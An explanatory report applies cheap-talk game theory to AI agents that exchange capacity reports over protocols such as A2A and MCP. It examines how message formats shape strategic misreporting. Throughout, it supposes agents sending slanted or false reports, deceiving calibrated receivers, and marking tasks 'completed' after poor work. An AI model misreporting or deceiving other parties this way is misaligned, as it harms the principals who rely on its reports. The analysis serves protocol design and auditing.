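# How message formats and available actions affect strategic misreporting between AI agents

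## Senders, receivers and what counts as misrepresentation

Strategic misreporting occurs when an agent with private information sends a false or slanted message because it gains from the reader's response. Economists study it through sender-receiver games, in which one party knows a fact and sends a message, and another reads it and acts. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision. They now interact in the same way, because companies let them ask one another for information and act on the answers.

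A factory's sales agent might tell a buyer's purchasing agent how much spare capacity the factory has next month. The buyer does best by ordering exactly what the factory can make on time. If it orders more, some goods arrive late, and if it orders less, it has to buy the rest elsewhere at a higher price. The factory earns money on every unit and bears only part of the cost of lateness, so it does best with a somewhat larger order. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes a real counterpart in advertising, where seller agents answer deal proposals for publishers and buyer agents open the negotiations for agencies.

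In these games, the supplier's agent is the sender and the buyer's agent is the receiver. The spare capacity is the state, written ω. The report is the message, and the order is the action, written a. Each side's payoff depends on both the order and the true capacity. The message space is the set of messages the protocol allows the sender to send, and the action space is the set of orders the receiver can place. A format is a rule about what a message may look like, such as free text, a number or a choice from a list.

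Capacity, ω, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver's loss from action a is (a − ω)², which is smallest at a = ω. The sender's loss is (a − ω − b)², which is smallest at a = ω + b. The bias b is how far the sender's preferred action lies above the receiver's. If b = 0.1 and the true capacity is 0.4, the buyer's ideal order is 0.4 and the supplier's is 0.5.

Suppose the buyer's agent is a literal receiver, which takes each message at its stated meaning and so orders whatever amount the supplier reports. A truthful report of "0.4" gives the supplier a loss of 0.01, while a report of "0.5" reduces that loss to zero and gives the buyer a loss of 0.01. Ordering what the supplier reports is therefore not an incentive-compatible rule, meaning one under which the sender does best by reporting truthfully. A calibrated receiver, which has learned which states the sender's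 messages come from, would start to subtract 0.1 from every report, and the supplier would then gain by adding 0.2 to the true amount.

Neither of these stages is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Which equilibria exist depends on the kind of message. Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind no one and can't be checked by the receiver. It always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If the buyer's agent ignores every report, the supplier's agent has no reason to make its reports informative, and the buyer's agent is right to ignore uninformative reports. The buyer's agent then orders 1/2, the average capacity, and its expected loss is the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12 or about 0.083. When the bias is small enough, there are also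 better equilibria in which the sender conveys coarse information about the state.

Incentive compatibility alone is easy to achieve. A buyer's agent that orders 1/2 regardless of what the supplier reports gives the supplier no reason to misreport, but it also makes no use of the report. It is harder to design a rule under which the sender does best by reporting truthfully and the receiver still uses the report.

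### Lies, deception and damage

"Misreporting" covers several things that can occur separately. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes them by how much one has to know to recognise each.

Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the true state. Suppose that for every set of states, the language contains a message that both sides understand as "the state is in this set". The message is a lie if the set leaves out the true state, true if the set includes it, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. If capacity is 0.4, "capacity is above 0.3" is true but not the whole truth. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

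This definition doesn't depend on the buyer's reaction or the supplier's intention, although many philosophers require an intention to deceive. Sobel supports leaving intention out by citing an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories. The stories differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. People most often judged the statement to be a lie in the four stories where the speaker believed it was false. The definition is also convenient for software, because an auditor can compare a logged message with the data the agent held, while a language model's intentions are much harder to establish.

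A misreport is a message whose accepted meaning is false in the actual state. An agent that unknowingly passes on a stale inventory figure misreports without lying. In the running example, the sender always knows ω, so misreporting and lying are the same.

Deception requires a model of what the listener will believe. In Sobel's definition, a message m is deceptive if the sender had another message n available that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. The beliefs after n are closer if they give the true state some weight and the beliefs after m equal p times the beliefs after n, plus (1 − p) times some beliefs that give the true state no weight, with p less than 1. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the listener to an action that was better for them in the true state.

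A lie need not deceive. Let b = 0, and suppose that supplier agents report capacity 0.1 too high out of trade habit and that every buyer's agent knows it. A factory with 0.4 reports "0.5", the buyer's agent concludes that capacity is 0.4, and it orders 0.4. The message is a lie, yet the belief is accurate and the order is right. Sobel's own example is the inflated letter of recommendation that every reader discounts. (With a positive bias the habit would not stay at 0.1, for the reason given above.)

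Deception does not require a lie either. Suppose capacity is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the true value is 0.2, and the buyer's agent believes what it reads. The message "We have spare capacity next month" is true, but it leaves the agent with a probability of one third on each value, so the agent orders 0.5. The message "capacity is 0.2" would have made the agent certain of the true value. The agent's actual belief is 1/3 of that certainty plus 2/3 of a belief split evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, so the definition applies with p = 1/3. The message is also damaging, because the buyer loses 0.09 when it could have lost nothing.

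The vague message does not change the buyer's beliefs, so it would not count as deceptive if prior beliefs were the baseline. Sobel considers that baseline but prefers to compare a message with the others the sender could have sent. One of his objections to using prior beliefs is that a sender may then have no way to avoid deceiving.

This choice matters for protocol design because it makes deception depend on which messages are available. If a form that asks only "spare capacity: yes or no" replaces free text, then at 0.2 "yes" is the most accurate answer available, so it does not count as deception. The buyer's agent still forms the same belief and places the same bad order. A designer can therefore stop a message from counting as deceptive by removing the more honest alternative.

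A calibrated receiver can still be deceived. Suppose that a supplier's capacity is equally likely to be low or high, and that the supplier says "high" whenever capacity is high and half the time when it is low. A calibrated buyer's agent that reads "high" puts the probability of high capacity at 2/3, which is correct on average. But when capacity is low, the message "high" misleads the agent by Sobel's definition, because "low" would have given it a more accurate belief. Sobel shows that such deception can persist in equilibrium. A receiver may know that some messages will damage it and still do better by listening than under babbling, where messages have no influence and so cannot deceive or damage it.

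Counting lies is no better as a measure. In cheap talk, swapping the message labels in any informative equilibrium gives another equilibrium where the receiver takes the same action in every state. As Sobel notes, the labels can be swapped so that every sender lies. In the standard model with a biased sender, each equilibrium outcome can also arise with the sender making only true but imprecise statements. The number of lies can therefore change completely without changing what the receiver learns.

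The receiver's loss is the better yardstick, and it serves the sender's side as well. A calibrated receiver's errors average out to zero, so expanding the square in the sender's loss gives

sender's average loss = receiver's average loss + b².

With b = 0.1, the supplier loses about 0.093 on average under babbling and only 0.01 if the buyer always learns the truth. Before it knows its capacity, the supplier would therefore choose to be unable to misreport, because its incentive to misreport arises only afterwards, when it chooses each individual report.

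### The formats that AI agents use now

The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are open standards. A2A covers one agent delegating work to another, and MCP covers an agent using a tool or data source. A2A treats the agent doing the work as opaque, so the agent that requests the work, called the client, does not see the other agent's tools, memory or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The protocol is therefore designed on the assumption that the agent doing the work has private information.

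A2A's messages are close to free text, so the message space is almost unlimited. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 data model, each part of a message holds text, raw bytes, a web address or arbitrary structured data. A client can list the outputs it will accept, but only by media type, such as plain text or an image. A2A also has no rule about how large an order a client may place after reading the answer.

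The protocol has one small, fixed set of labels for a task's progress: submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, and two for a task that is waiting for input or authorization. These labels restrict what the client can do next. For example, Ghumare points out that trying to cancel a finished task produces an error. But "completed" is also a report from an agent with a stake in the outcome, and the agent can send it after doing the work badly.

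MCP makes more use of typed fields. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's 28 July announcement of its current specification, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, says that a tool may come with a schema, which lists the fields its result must contain and the type of each. The program that offers the tool must then return results that fit the schema, and the client should check that they do. In one example, a weather tool returns a number for temperature, a string for conditions and a number for humidity. The check covers the form of the result and not its accuracy, so a reported temperature of 22.5 would pass even on a freezing day.

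Menus narrow the message space further. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) covers asking a user for information and permits short text, numbers between a minimum and a maximum, yes-or-no answers, and one or several choices from a list. The user can also decline or cancel. These rules were written for questions to people, but an AI agent could also choose from a list of options.

Stock reporting already uses both menus and numbers. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, which sets out how merchants list their products, has a field for an explicit availability value such as "in_stock". Documentation from commercetools, a commerce software company, maps a merchant's records to that field as in stock, out of stock or preorder. It also maps them to a second, recommended field for the quantity, such as 25. A merchant with 3 units could truthfully select "in_stock" and still overstate the quantity.

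A tool call can also limit the actions available to the receiver. If the buyer's agent can order only through a tool whose quantity field accepts at most 0.8, no report from the supplier can produce an order of 0.9. Under MCP, the list of tools may vary with the caller's authorization, so an operator can give one agent a narrower action space than another.

These checks all test a message's form, not whether its content is true. Model Context Protocol acknowledges the problem in one place, where it tells clients to distrust a tool's description of its own behavior unless the server offering it is trusted. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon report that A2A has a related gap because it does not carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. They wrote their own extension to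 supply that information.

### The design question

The designer of such an exchange usually cannot set b to zero, since the supplier and the buyer are different companies. Views differ on what, if anything, the designer can change to keep the receiver's loss small. The most pessimistic view is that the conflict of interest limits what any format can convey, and new message rules cannot raise that limit. A second view favors a smaller vocabulary, because a sender that cannot exaggerate slightly may prefer the true option to a large exaggeration. A third favors a richer language, on the ground that agents who share one can make credible statements that a fixed code has no words for. A fourth proposal leaves the messages alone and binds the receiver in advance to a limited set of responses, so that exaggeration gains the sender little or nothing. A fifth is to build institutions around the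 channel: mediators, quotas on how often a sender may make a given claim, demands for evidence, and penalties for false reports.

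## The view that conflicting interests limit every format

The pessimistic view goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They proved that if the receiver understands the sender's bias, the sender can convey only which of several ranges the state lies in. As the bias grows, the ranges become fewer and wider. On this view, the bias determines how much the receiver can learn, and the vocabulary matters only when it is too small to convey that much.

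### Why exact reports fail

If the buyer's agent takes exact reports at face value, the supplier gains by adding b to them, as in the earlier example with capacity 0.4. The same holds for any code the buyer's agent has learned to read, whether it uses numbers, sentences or colored flags, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium for any positive b.

Similar reasoning shows how far apart the buyer's possible orders must lie. Take two orders, a₁ < a₂, that both occur in some equilibrium. A supplier accepts the lower one only if its ideal order, ω + b, is no higher than the midpoint between them. Every supplier that brings about a₁ therefore has a capacity of at most (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b. With squared-error losses, the buyer's best reply to a message is the average capacity of the suppliers that send it, so a₁ is itself at most (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b. Rearranging gives

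a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2b.

With b = 0.04, orders must be at least 0.08 apart, so no more than 13 of them fit between 0 and 1. The proof never mentions the messages, so it holds for a language of any size. (The true maximum at this bias turns out to be four.)

Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers many other losses and distributions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and gives a counterexample. It also provides a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

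### How long each cell must be

If a supplier prefers the higher of two orders, so does every supplier with more capacity. The capacities of suppliers that receive the same order therefore form an unbroken range, or cell. Let N cells have boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1 and lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N. The buyer's agent learns only which cell the supplier is in, so it orders the cell's midpoint.

A supplier exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighboring orders. If it strictly preferred the upper one, suppliers just below the boundary would prefer it too and would switch messages. The lower order lies ℓ_j/2 below the boundary and the upper order lies ℓ_{j+1}/2 above it, while the supplier's ideal lies b above it. Equal distances from the ideal require

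ℓ_j/2 + b = ℓ_{j+1}/2 − b, so ℓ_{j+1} = ℓ_j + 4b.

Each cell is 4b longer than the one below it. High reports have to be vague to be believable. A supplier near the top of its cell would like to overstate a little, and it holds back only because the next message up would bring a larger order than even the supplier wants.

The lengths must add up to 1, which gives Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

ℓ₁ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

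An equilibrium with N cells exists if this first length is positive. The maximum number of cells, N(b), is therefore the largest whole number N with N(N − 1) < 1/(2b), which equals −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b) rounded up to a whole number. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states the same condition as thresholds, with two cells requiring a conflict below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24.

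At b = 0.04, four cells are feasible because 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96, which is less than 1. Dividing the remaining 0.04 equally among the four cells gives the first a length of 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the orders are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A supplier at the 0.18 boundary is indifferent between the orders on either side, as the construction requires, because its ideal order of 0.22 is 0.125 away from both 0.095 and 0.345.

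Within a cell of length ℓ, the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that cell with probability ℓ. The receiver's loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the cells, which is 0.0132 here, compared with 0.0833 under babbling. The top cell accounts for about three quarters of that loss. A supplier with capacity 0.6 receives an order of 0.755, although the buyer would like to order 0.6 and the supplier would like 0.64. Both would gain if the supplier could credibly say "0.6", but suppliers with slightly less capacity would then say it too.

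At b = 0.12, three cells would need a first cell of negative length, so two is the maximum. The two cells have lengths 0.26 and 0.74 and lead to orders of 0.13 and 0.63. The supplier at the boundary, 0.26, wants an order of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both orders. The receiver's loss rises to 0.0352.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) bases a test for language models on this game and includes the calculations for the first four rows below. The last row follows from the formulas above.

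| Bias b | Most cells | Boundaries | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

Substituting the cell lengths into the loss gives a formula that separates two costs:

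receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss that N equal cells would produce, and the second is the extra loss from making them unequal. At b = 0.04 the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so the unevenness of the cells adds more loss than their small number.

Communication ends at b = 1/4, where the first of two cells shrinks to nothing. A supplier with no spare capacity wants an order of b. It would get 0 if it admitted having no capacity and 1/2 if it blended in with everyone else. Once b reaches 1/4, it no longer prefers to admit it, so no lower cell can form. The two agents still agree on much at that point, since both want larger orders when capacity is larger. The approach to babbling is gradual. At b = 0.24 there are still two cells, but the lower one has length 0.02 and the receiver's loss is already 0.0784.

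### Spare messages become synonyms

Any outcome that two agents can reach in equilibrium with a small vocabulary is also an equilibrium outcome with a larger one. The proof starts from an equilibrium under the small vocabulary and adds a new message, m′. The receiver responds to m′ exactly as it does to some message m that the sender already uses. Whenever the sender would have sent m, it now tosses a coin to choose between m and m′, with the same odds in every state. The receiver therefore holds the same beliefs after either message, so its best response to m is also a best response to m′. The sender can't gain by deviating, because m′ leads to no new action. Each state leads to the same action as before, and the same step works for every further message.

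Cutting a large vocabulary can therefore remove equilibria, but it cannot make the best equilibrium better, whether one counts the receiver's loss, the sender's or their sum. The proof does not depend on the uniform distribution or on squared errors, so it also covers cheap talk about price, quality or delivery dates.

Crawford and Sobel's equilibria already allow this freedom. Blume, Board and Kawamura explain in *Noisy talk* (2007) that the senders in one cell can randomize over any set of messages, in any proportions, as long as no other cell uses those messages. Blume, Lai and Lim observe in their survey of the theory and experiments, also titled *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017), that Crawford and Sobel left the message space unspecified, since it does not affect the analysis once it can support every equilibrium outcome.

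The table shows the best equilibrium at b = 0.04 for vocabularies of different sizes.

| Messages the format allows | Boundaries | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 5 or more, including free text | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |

A yes-or-no field leaves the buyer worse off here, because it allows two cells where the bias would allow four. Allowing more than four messages changes nothing. A field that accepts capacity to two decimal places has 101 possible values, but a calibrated buyer's agent would treat "0.52" and "0.97" alike. Going from three messages to four also helps very little, since the extra cell covers only 1% of states.

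Even a menu with one honest option per state can go partly unused. Blume, Lai and Lim give an example with three states, which can be thought of as a supplier having plenty, some or no spare capacity. A supplier with some wants to pass for one with plenty. A supplier with none wants to pass for one with some, but would do badly if the buyer believed it had plenty. In one equilibrium, the first two types of supplier select "plenty" and the third selects "none". Nobody selects "some", and the buyer's agent could treat "some" the same as "plenty" if it ever appeared, which would leave no supplier with a reason to select it.

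*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a game with n possible states, any average payoff the sender can get in equilibrium is also available in an equilibrium with at most n messages. Allowing more than n messages therefore can't raise the sender's best average equilibrium payoff.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

N(b) is the maximum number of cells, but nothing so far ensures that the agents reach it. At b = 0.04, there are equilibria with one, two, three and four cells, and the table above gives their losses.

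Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most cells. Both agents prefer it before the sender learns the state, because in every equilibrium the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b². Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument compelling. The sender already knows the state when it speaks, and senders in different states prefer different equilibria. For example, a supplier with capacity 0.46 wants an order of 0.5, which it gets under babbling, but it gets only 0.345 in the four-cell equilibrium.

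The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not help either, because they work by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. In cheap talk, the agents can use every message as a synonym for another, so no message is unexpected.

Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call "no incentive to separate", which requires that the sender in the lowest state do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its state. If the buyer knew that a supplier had no spare capacity, it would order 0, which is b away from the supplier's ideal order. In equilibrium the supplier gets an order of ℓ₁/2, which is at least as good for it only if ℓ₁ is at most 4b, or 0.16 when b = 0.04. The length of the first cell, ℓ₁, is 1 under babbling, 0.42 with two cells and 0.173 with three, so these three equilibria fail the condition. With four cells ℓ₁ is 0.01,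 and the condition holds.

The pattern is general. In the running example, an equilibrium with one more cell exists exactly when the first cell is longer than 4b, so only the equilibrium with N(b) cells passes. A supplier that normally gains by exaggerating would want to prove that it has nothing because, when the buyer's agent groups it with much larger suppliers, it gets an order far above even its own inflated ideal.

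Chen and colleagues defend the condition by changing the game slightly. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. This seems a fair description of a population of AI agents, some of which may be honest or credulous by training. In a second version, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these changes shrink to zero, the equilibria in which senders with higher states send higher messages approach equilibria that satisfy the condition. (In the second version, the receiver's action must also rise with the message.) The argument depends on the ordering of messages. If the agents may use messages in any order, and there are finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can be the limit of equilibria in the first version.

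In the later paper *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) rely on the same kind of ordering. They require agents to use monotonic strategies, so that higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions. Under a regularity condition, only one equilibrium survives when these agents repeatedly discard any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Agents that keep adjusting to each other's latest behavior also reach this equilibrium.

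Given these results, a sensible format can't improve on the best equilibrium that two agents' bias permits, but it may help them find it. Blume, Lai and Lim argue that the agents have a chance of conveying anything only if some messages have an agreed meaning or at least an obvious association with states or actions. A number field, for example, has an obvious order that a set of arbitrary codes lacks.

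### Larger games

The running example has a formula for its best equilibrium. Real exchanges usually have more dimensions, such as quantity, price, quality and delivery date, and may have no such formula. Babichenko and colleagues studied cheap talk with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, since babbling is always one. Finding the sender's best equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such game unless P = NP.

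Approximating the best value to within a certain small constant is also NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the receiver can do any better than under babbling.

An example with two equally likely states and four actions illustrates the search. Under babbling the sender's average payoff is 0. In its best equilibrium it gets 1/2, but only because the receiver tosses a coin between two equally good actions after each message. The coin tosses make the sender indifferent between the messages; without them, it would always send the one it preferred. An algorithm therefore has to find the right grouping of states and the right randomization together. If the sender could commit in advance to a reporting policy, it could get 1, and linear programming would find that policy efficiently.

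The proof translates a variant of the 3-SAT logic problem into a cheap-talk game. The problem's variables and clauses become states, which a good equilibrium has to group consistently. The resulting games have many states and many actions. Babichenko and colleagues found efficient algorithms for games with a fixed number of states, and for games where the receiver has only two actions, such as a buyer's agent that can only accept or reject a standard order. For richer games, the hardness result concerns the worst case, and a particular trading protocol may well be easier. Still, a designer can't count on being able to calculate how much a given pair of agents could communicate, but the synonym argument holds without that calculation.

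### What the limit depends on

The case against changing formats is strong if its assumptions hold. It assumes a single one-way exchange over an error-free channel, with messages that don't directly affect payoffs. It also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias but can't check the messages, that each agent best-responds to the other, and that the receiver can't commit to a response in advance.

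Channel errors undermine the synonym argument in particular. In Blume, Board and Kawamura's model, the channel sometimes replaces a message with a random one, and the receiver doesn't know when this has happened. The more messages a cell uses, the more often the random message is one of them, so the number of synonyms affects what each message implies. Different divisions of the vocabulary therefore lead to different outcomes.

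In the worked example, b = 0.1. Without errors, there are two cells, divided at 0.3, and the receiver's loss is 0.0308. With errors, 1 message in 126 is random. Suppliers with capacity below 0.04 choose at random from almost the whole vocabulary, while those in each of two higher cells, from 0.04 to 0.32 and from 0.32 to 1, use a single message. Nearly every error therefore looks like a report of very low capacity. Because of this, the buyer's agent answers such reports with an order of 0.1 instead of 0.02, which is closer to what those suppliers want. That makes the third cell possible, and the receiver's loss falls to 0.0300 even after counting the errors. The gain is small, but noise can also let some information through when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, a range in which a perfect channel carries none.

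More conversation can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a result by Krishna and Morgan in which both agents first exchange messages, and a random element in those messages determines whether the sender will reveal more later. This works better than the best single message for almost every bias. They also describe work by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. In that setting, a sender that shares the receiver's preferences can reveal the state exactly when it is low enough.

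Conclusions that assume messages are free may change if messages carry even a small cost. *Private Languages* (2026) studies a sender that has a private reference point, or anchor, for its report and incurs a cost for departing from it. Reports can remain more informative than babbling even as that cost shrinks to zero, and even when the anchor is pure noise. The small lying costs in Chen and colleagues' work only select among equilibria that already exist, but the cost of departing from an anchor can change how much the agents communicate. An agent whose training leaves it with a slight pull toward a particular answer might therefore behave quite differently from an agent without one.

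Finally, the limit applies to a sender that chooses each message separately and takes the receiver's interpretation as given. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead consider a receiver that estimates what the messages mean from a record of states and messages. This receiver can decode any consistent exaggeration, so the sender's loss depends on its whole pattern of reporting. At b = 0.12, the sender loses 0.0144 on average if it reports exactly or always adds the same amount, and 0.0496 if it reports only which of the two equilibrium cells contains the state.

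## The view that coarser formats can make truthful reports pay

The synonym argument is about the best equilibrium between two agents that already know how to interpret each other's messages. Agents that meet through a new protocol start from its documentation, which defines each message. The case for coarser formats starts from these defined meanings. If they are far enough apart, a sender can't exaggerate only slightly.

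### Labels that drift

Suppose a form offers two labels for spare capacity, "low" for anything below 0.5 and "high" for the rest, and each supplier wants an order that exceeds its capacity by b = 0.08. A literal receiver orders the midpoint of the stated range, 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". A supplier with capacity 0.3 wants an order of 0.38, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it truthfully reports "low". A supplier prefers "high" only when its ideal order is above 0.5, which requires a capacity above 0.42. Suppliers with capacities between 0.42 and 0.5 therefore misreport, and all the others tell the truth.

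Fewer labels make misreports rarer, but they increase the loss of a buyer's agent that takes reports literally. With an exact number field, nearly every supplier would misreport to such an agent. With N equal labels, only suppliers within b below one of the N − 1 boundaries would misreport, so their share is (N − 1)b as long as each label covers a range wider than b. That is 8% with two labels and 40% with six. The agent's loss is 0.0240 with two labels, 0.0076 with six and 0.0064 with exact numbers.

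Suppose the buyer's agent now recalibrates by comparing past reports with the capacities later revealed. It learns that "low" means 0 to 0.42, and changes its orders to 0.21 for "low" and 0.71 for "high". The midpoint between the orders is now 0.46, so suppliers switch to "high" at 0.38. The buyer's agent recalibrates again, and the split moves further down.

| Round | Orders after "low" and "high" | Suppliers say "high" from | False reports | Receiver's loss |
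|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.42 | 8% | 0.0240 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.71 | 0.38 | 12% | 0.0248 |
| 3 | 0.19, 0.69 | 0.36 | 14% | 0.0258 |
| 4 | 0.18, 0.68 | 0.35 | 15% | 0.0265 |
| Limit | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.34 | 16% | 0.0272 |

Each new split equals half the old one plus 1/4 − b, so the split converges to 1/2 − 2b, and its distance from that limit halves every round. The limit is 0.34 here, which is the boundary of the two-cell equilibrium. Each recalibration is sensible given how suppliers are behaving at the time, but the buyer ends up worse off than when it believed the labels. It would have done better to keep its original orders, but an agent that can't commit to them in advance has no reason to keep them.

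A designer who knows the bias can skip the drift by defining "low" as "below 0.34" from the start. A literal receiver then orders 0.17 and 0.67. A supplier with capacity 0.34 wants 0.42, which is 0.25 away from both orders, so every supplier below the line prefers "low" and every supplier above it prefers "high". Literal and calibrated receivers behave alike, and nothing pushes the split away from 0.34. (If the designer has misjudged b, the drift starts again.)

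These labels remove the false reports, but they don't lower the loss of a calibrated receiver, which reaches the same 0.0272 after enough rounds with the badly placed labels. A newcomer can rely on the documentation, and an auditor can treat a report that contradicts the data as unusual. The difference is larger with more labels. If the form divides capacity into equal thirds, the boundaries drift from 0.333 and 0.667 to 0.013 and 0.347, and eventually 64% of reports are false by the form's definitions.

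Using only two labels loses little accuracy at this bias, because the best three-cell equilibrium has a loss of 0.0263 and its lowest cell covers just 1.3% of states. It loses much more when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, the best two labels give a loss of 0.0209, compared with 0.0033 for the seven cells that the bias allows. Both the number of labels and their position therefore have to suit the bias.

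### Removing bad equilibria

The synonym argument does not establish whether agents reach a good equilibrium, and a shorter menu of messages might help them do so. Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, makes the general case for restricting messages for this reason. He defines a mechanism as a set of messages for each participant and a fixed rule that turns messages into outcomes. A simplification keeps the rule but permits fewer messages.

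Simplifying a message format can remove equilibria that relied on messages that are no longer available. It can also add equilibria, because a participant who would have gained by deviating from them no longer has the message needed to do so. Milgrom calls a simplification "tight" if it never adds an equilibrium.

Milgrom's test for tightness is a property called outcome closure, which he described in a lecture, *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* (Milgrom, 2009). It holds if, when everyone else uses restricted messages, a participant can closely approximate any outcome it could get with an unrestricted message by sending a restricted one. Outcome closure implies tightness because if a participant could gain by sending a deleted message, some restricted message would give it nearly the same outcome, so it would already have had a reason to deviate under the restricted menu.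 Perez-Richet proves the converse in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms*. Without outcome closure, there are continuous preferences for which the restricted menu creates a new equilibrium.

Milgrom's main example is the auction of advertising positions beside search results. Suppose two advertisers compete for two positions and may bid separately on each. One bids high for the top position and nothing for the lower one, and the other does the reverse. The price of each position is the highest losing bid, which is zero, so the search company earns nothing. Neither advertiser gains by switching, since it would have to pay the other's high bid. Google's rule allowed each advertiser only one bid, which counted for every position. The lower of the two bids then sets the price of the top position, and the zero-revenue equilibrium disappears.

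Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, accept the result but show its limits. A tight simplification can't make the worst equilibrium worse, but it doesn't guarantee that good ones survive. When participants don't know one another's valuations, some tight simplifications leave no equilibrium that holds whatever those valuations are. In the search auction, advertisers who know one another's valuations can coordinate against the search company, but that knowledge also lets them reach the efficient outcome with a single bid each. In auctions for packages of goods, an efficient equilibrium may need a bid on every possible package if valuations are private. When valuations are common knowledge, a number of bids that grows with the square of the number of bidders is enough.

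A supplier reports private information, so the objection applies to its report. A more basic difference is that Milgrom's rule for turning messages into outcomes is fixed, whereas in cheap talk the receiver chooses its response. At b = 0.08, unrestricted messages allow equilibria with one, two and three cells. A two-label form removes the best of these, the three-cell equilibrium, but leaves the one-cell babbling equilibrium in place.

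The two labels split at 0.34 make honest reporting possible by creating a new equilibrium, which Milgrom's outcome closure test is meant to rule out. If the buyer's agent is a literal receiver that orders whatever number it reads, the two-label form is equivalent to a number field that accepts only 0.17 and 0.67. With the full field, a supplier with capacity 0.4 would write 0.48. With only two entries, it can't get an order close to that, so outcome closure fails and honest sorting at 0.34 becomes an equilibrium that the full field didn't have. A designer of reporting formats may want such an equilibrium, although an auctioneer has reason to fear new ones.

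### Coarsening what the sender knows

With a short menu, the supplier's agent still knows its exact capacity, and the suppliers just below a boundary are the ones with a reason to report the higher band. Another approach is to withhold the exact figure from the reporting agent. For example, the factory's inventory system could send the sales agent only the band that its capacity falls in. *Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) studies this kind of arrangement, in which the receiver limits how precisely the expert can observe the state but doesn't learn what the expert observes.

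Suppose the supplier's agent learns only which of N equal cells contains the capacity. It knows the cell's midpoint, m, and with squared-error losses it behaves as if the capacity were m. Its ideal order is m + b. If the buyer's agent orders the midpoint of the reported cell, a truthful report puts the order b below that ideal, while a report of the next cell puts it 1/N − b above. The truth is at least as good if b ≤ 1/N − b, so the condition is

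1/N ≥ 2b.

At b = 0.08 this allows six cells. An agent that knows only that capacity is between 1/3 and 1/2 has an ideal order of 0.497. Reporting truthfully leads to an order of 0.417, which is 0.080 too low, while reporting the next cell up leads to 0.583, which is 0.087 too high. The agent tells the truth because that gets the order slightly closer to its ideal. The receiver's loss is 1/(12 × 36), or about 0.0023, less than a tenth of the loss in the best equilibrium with a fully informed sender.

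| Arrangement at b = 0.08 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0897 |
| Fully informed sender, two labels split at 0.34 | 0.0272 | 0.0336 |
| Fully informed sender, best equilibrium (three cells) | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| Sender chooses the order itself | 0.0064 | 0 |
| Sender observes one of six equal cells | 0.0023 | 0.0087 |

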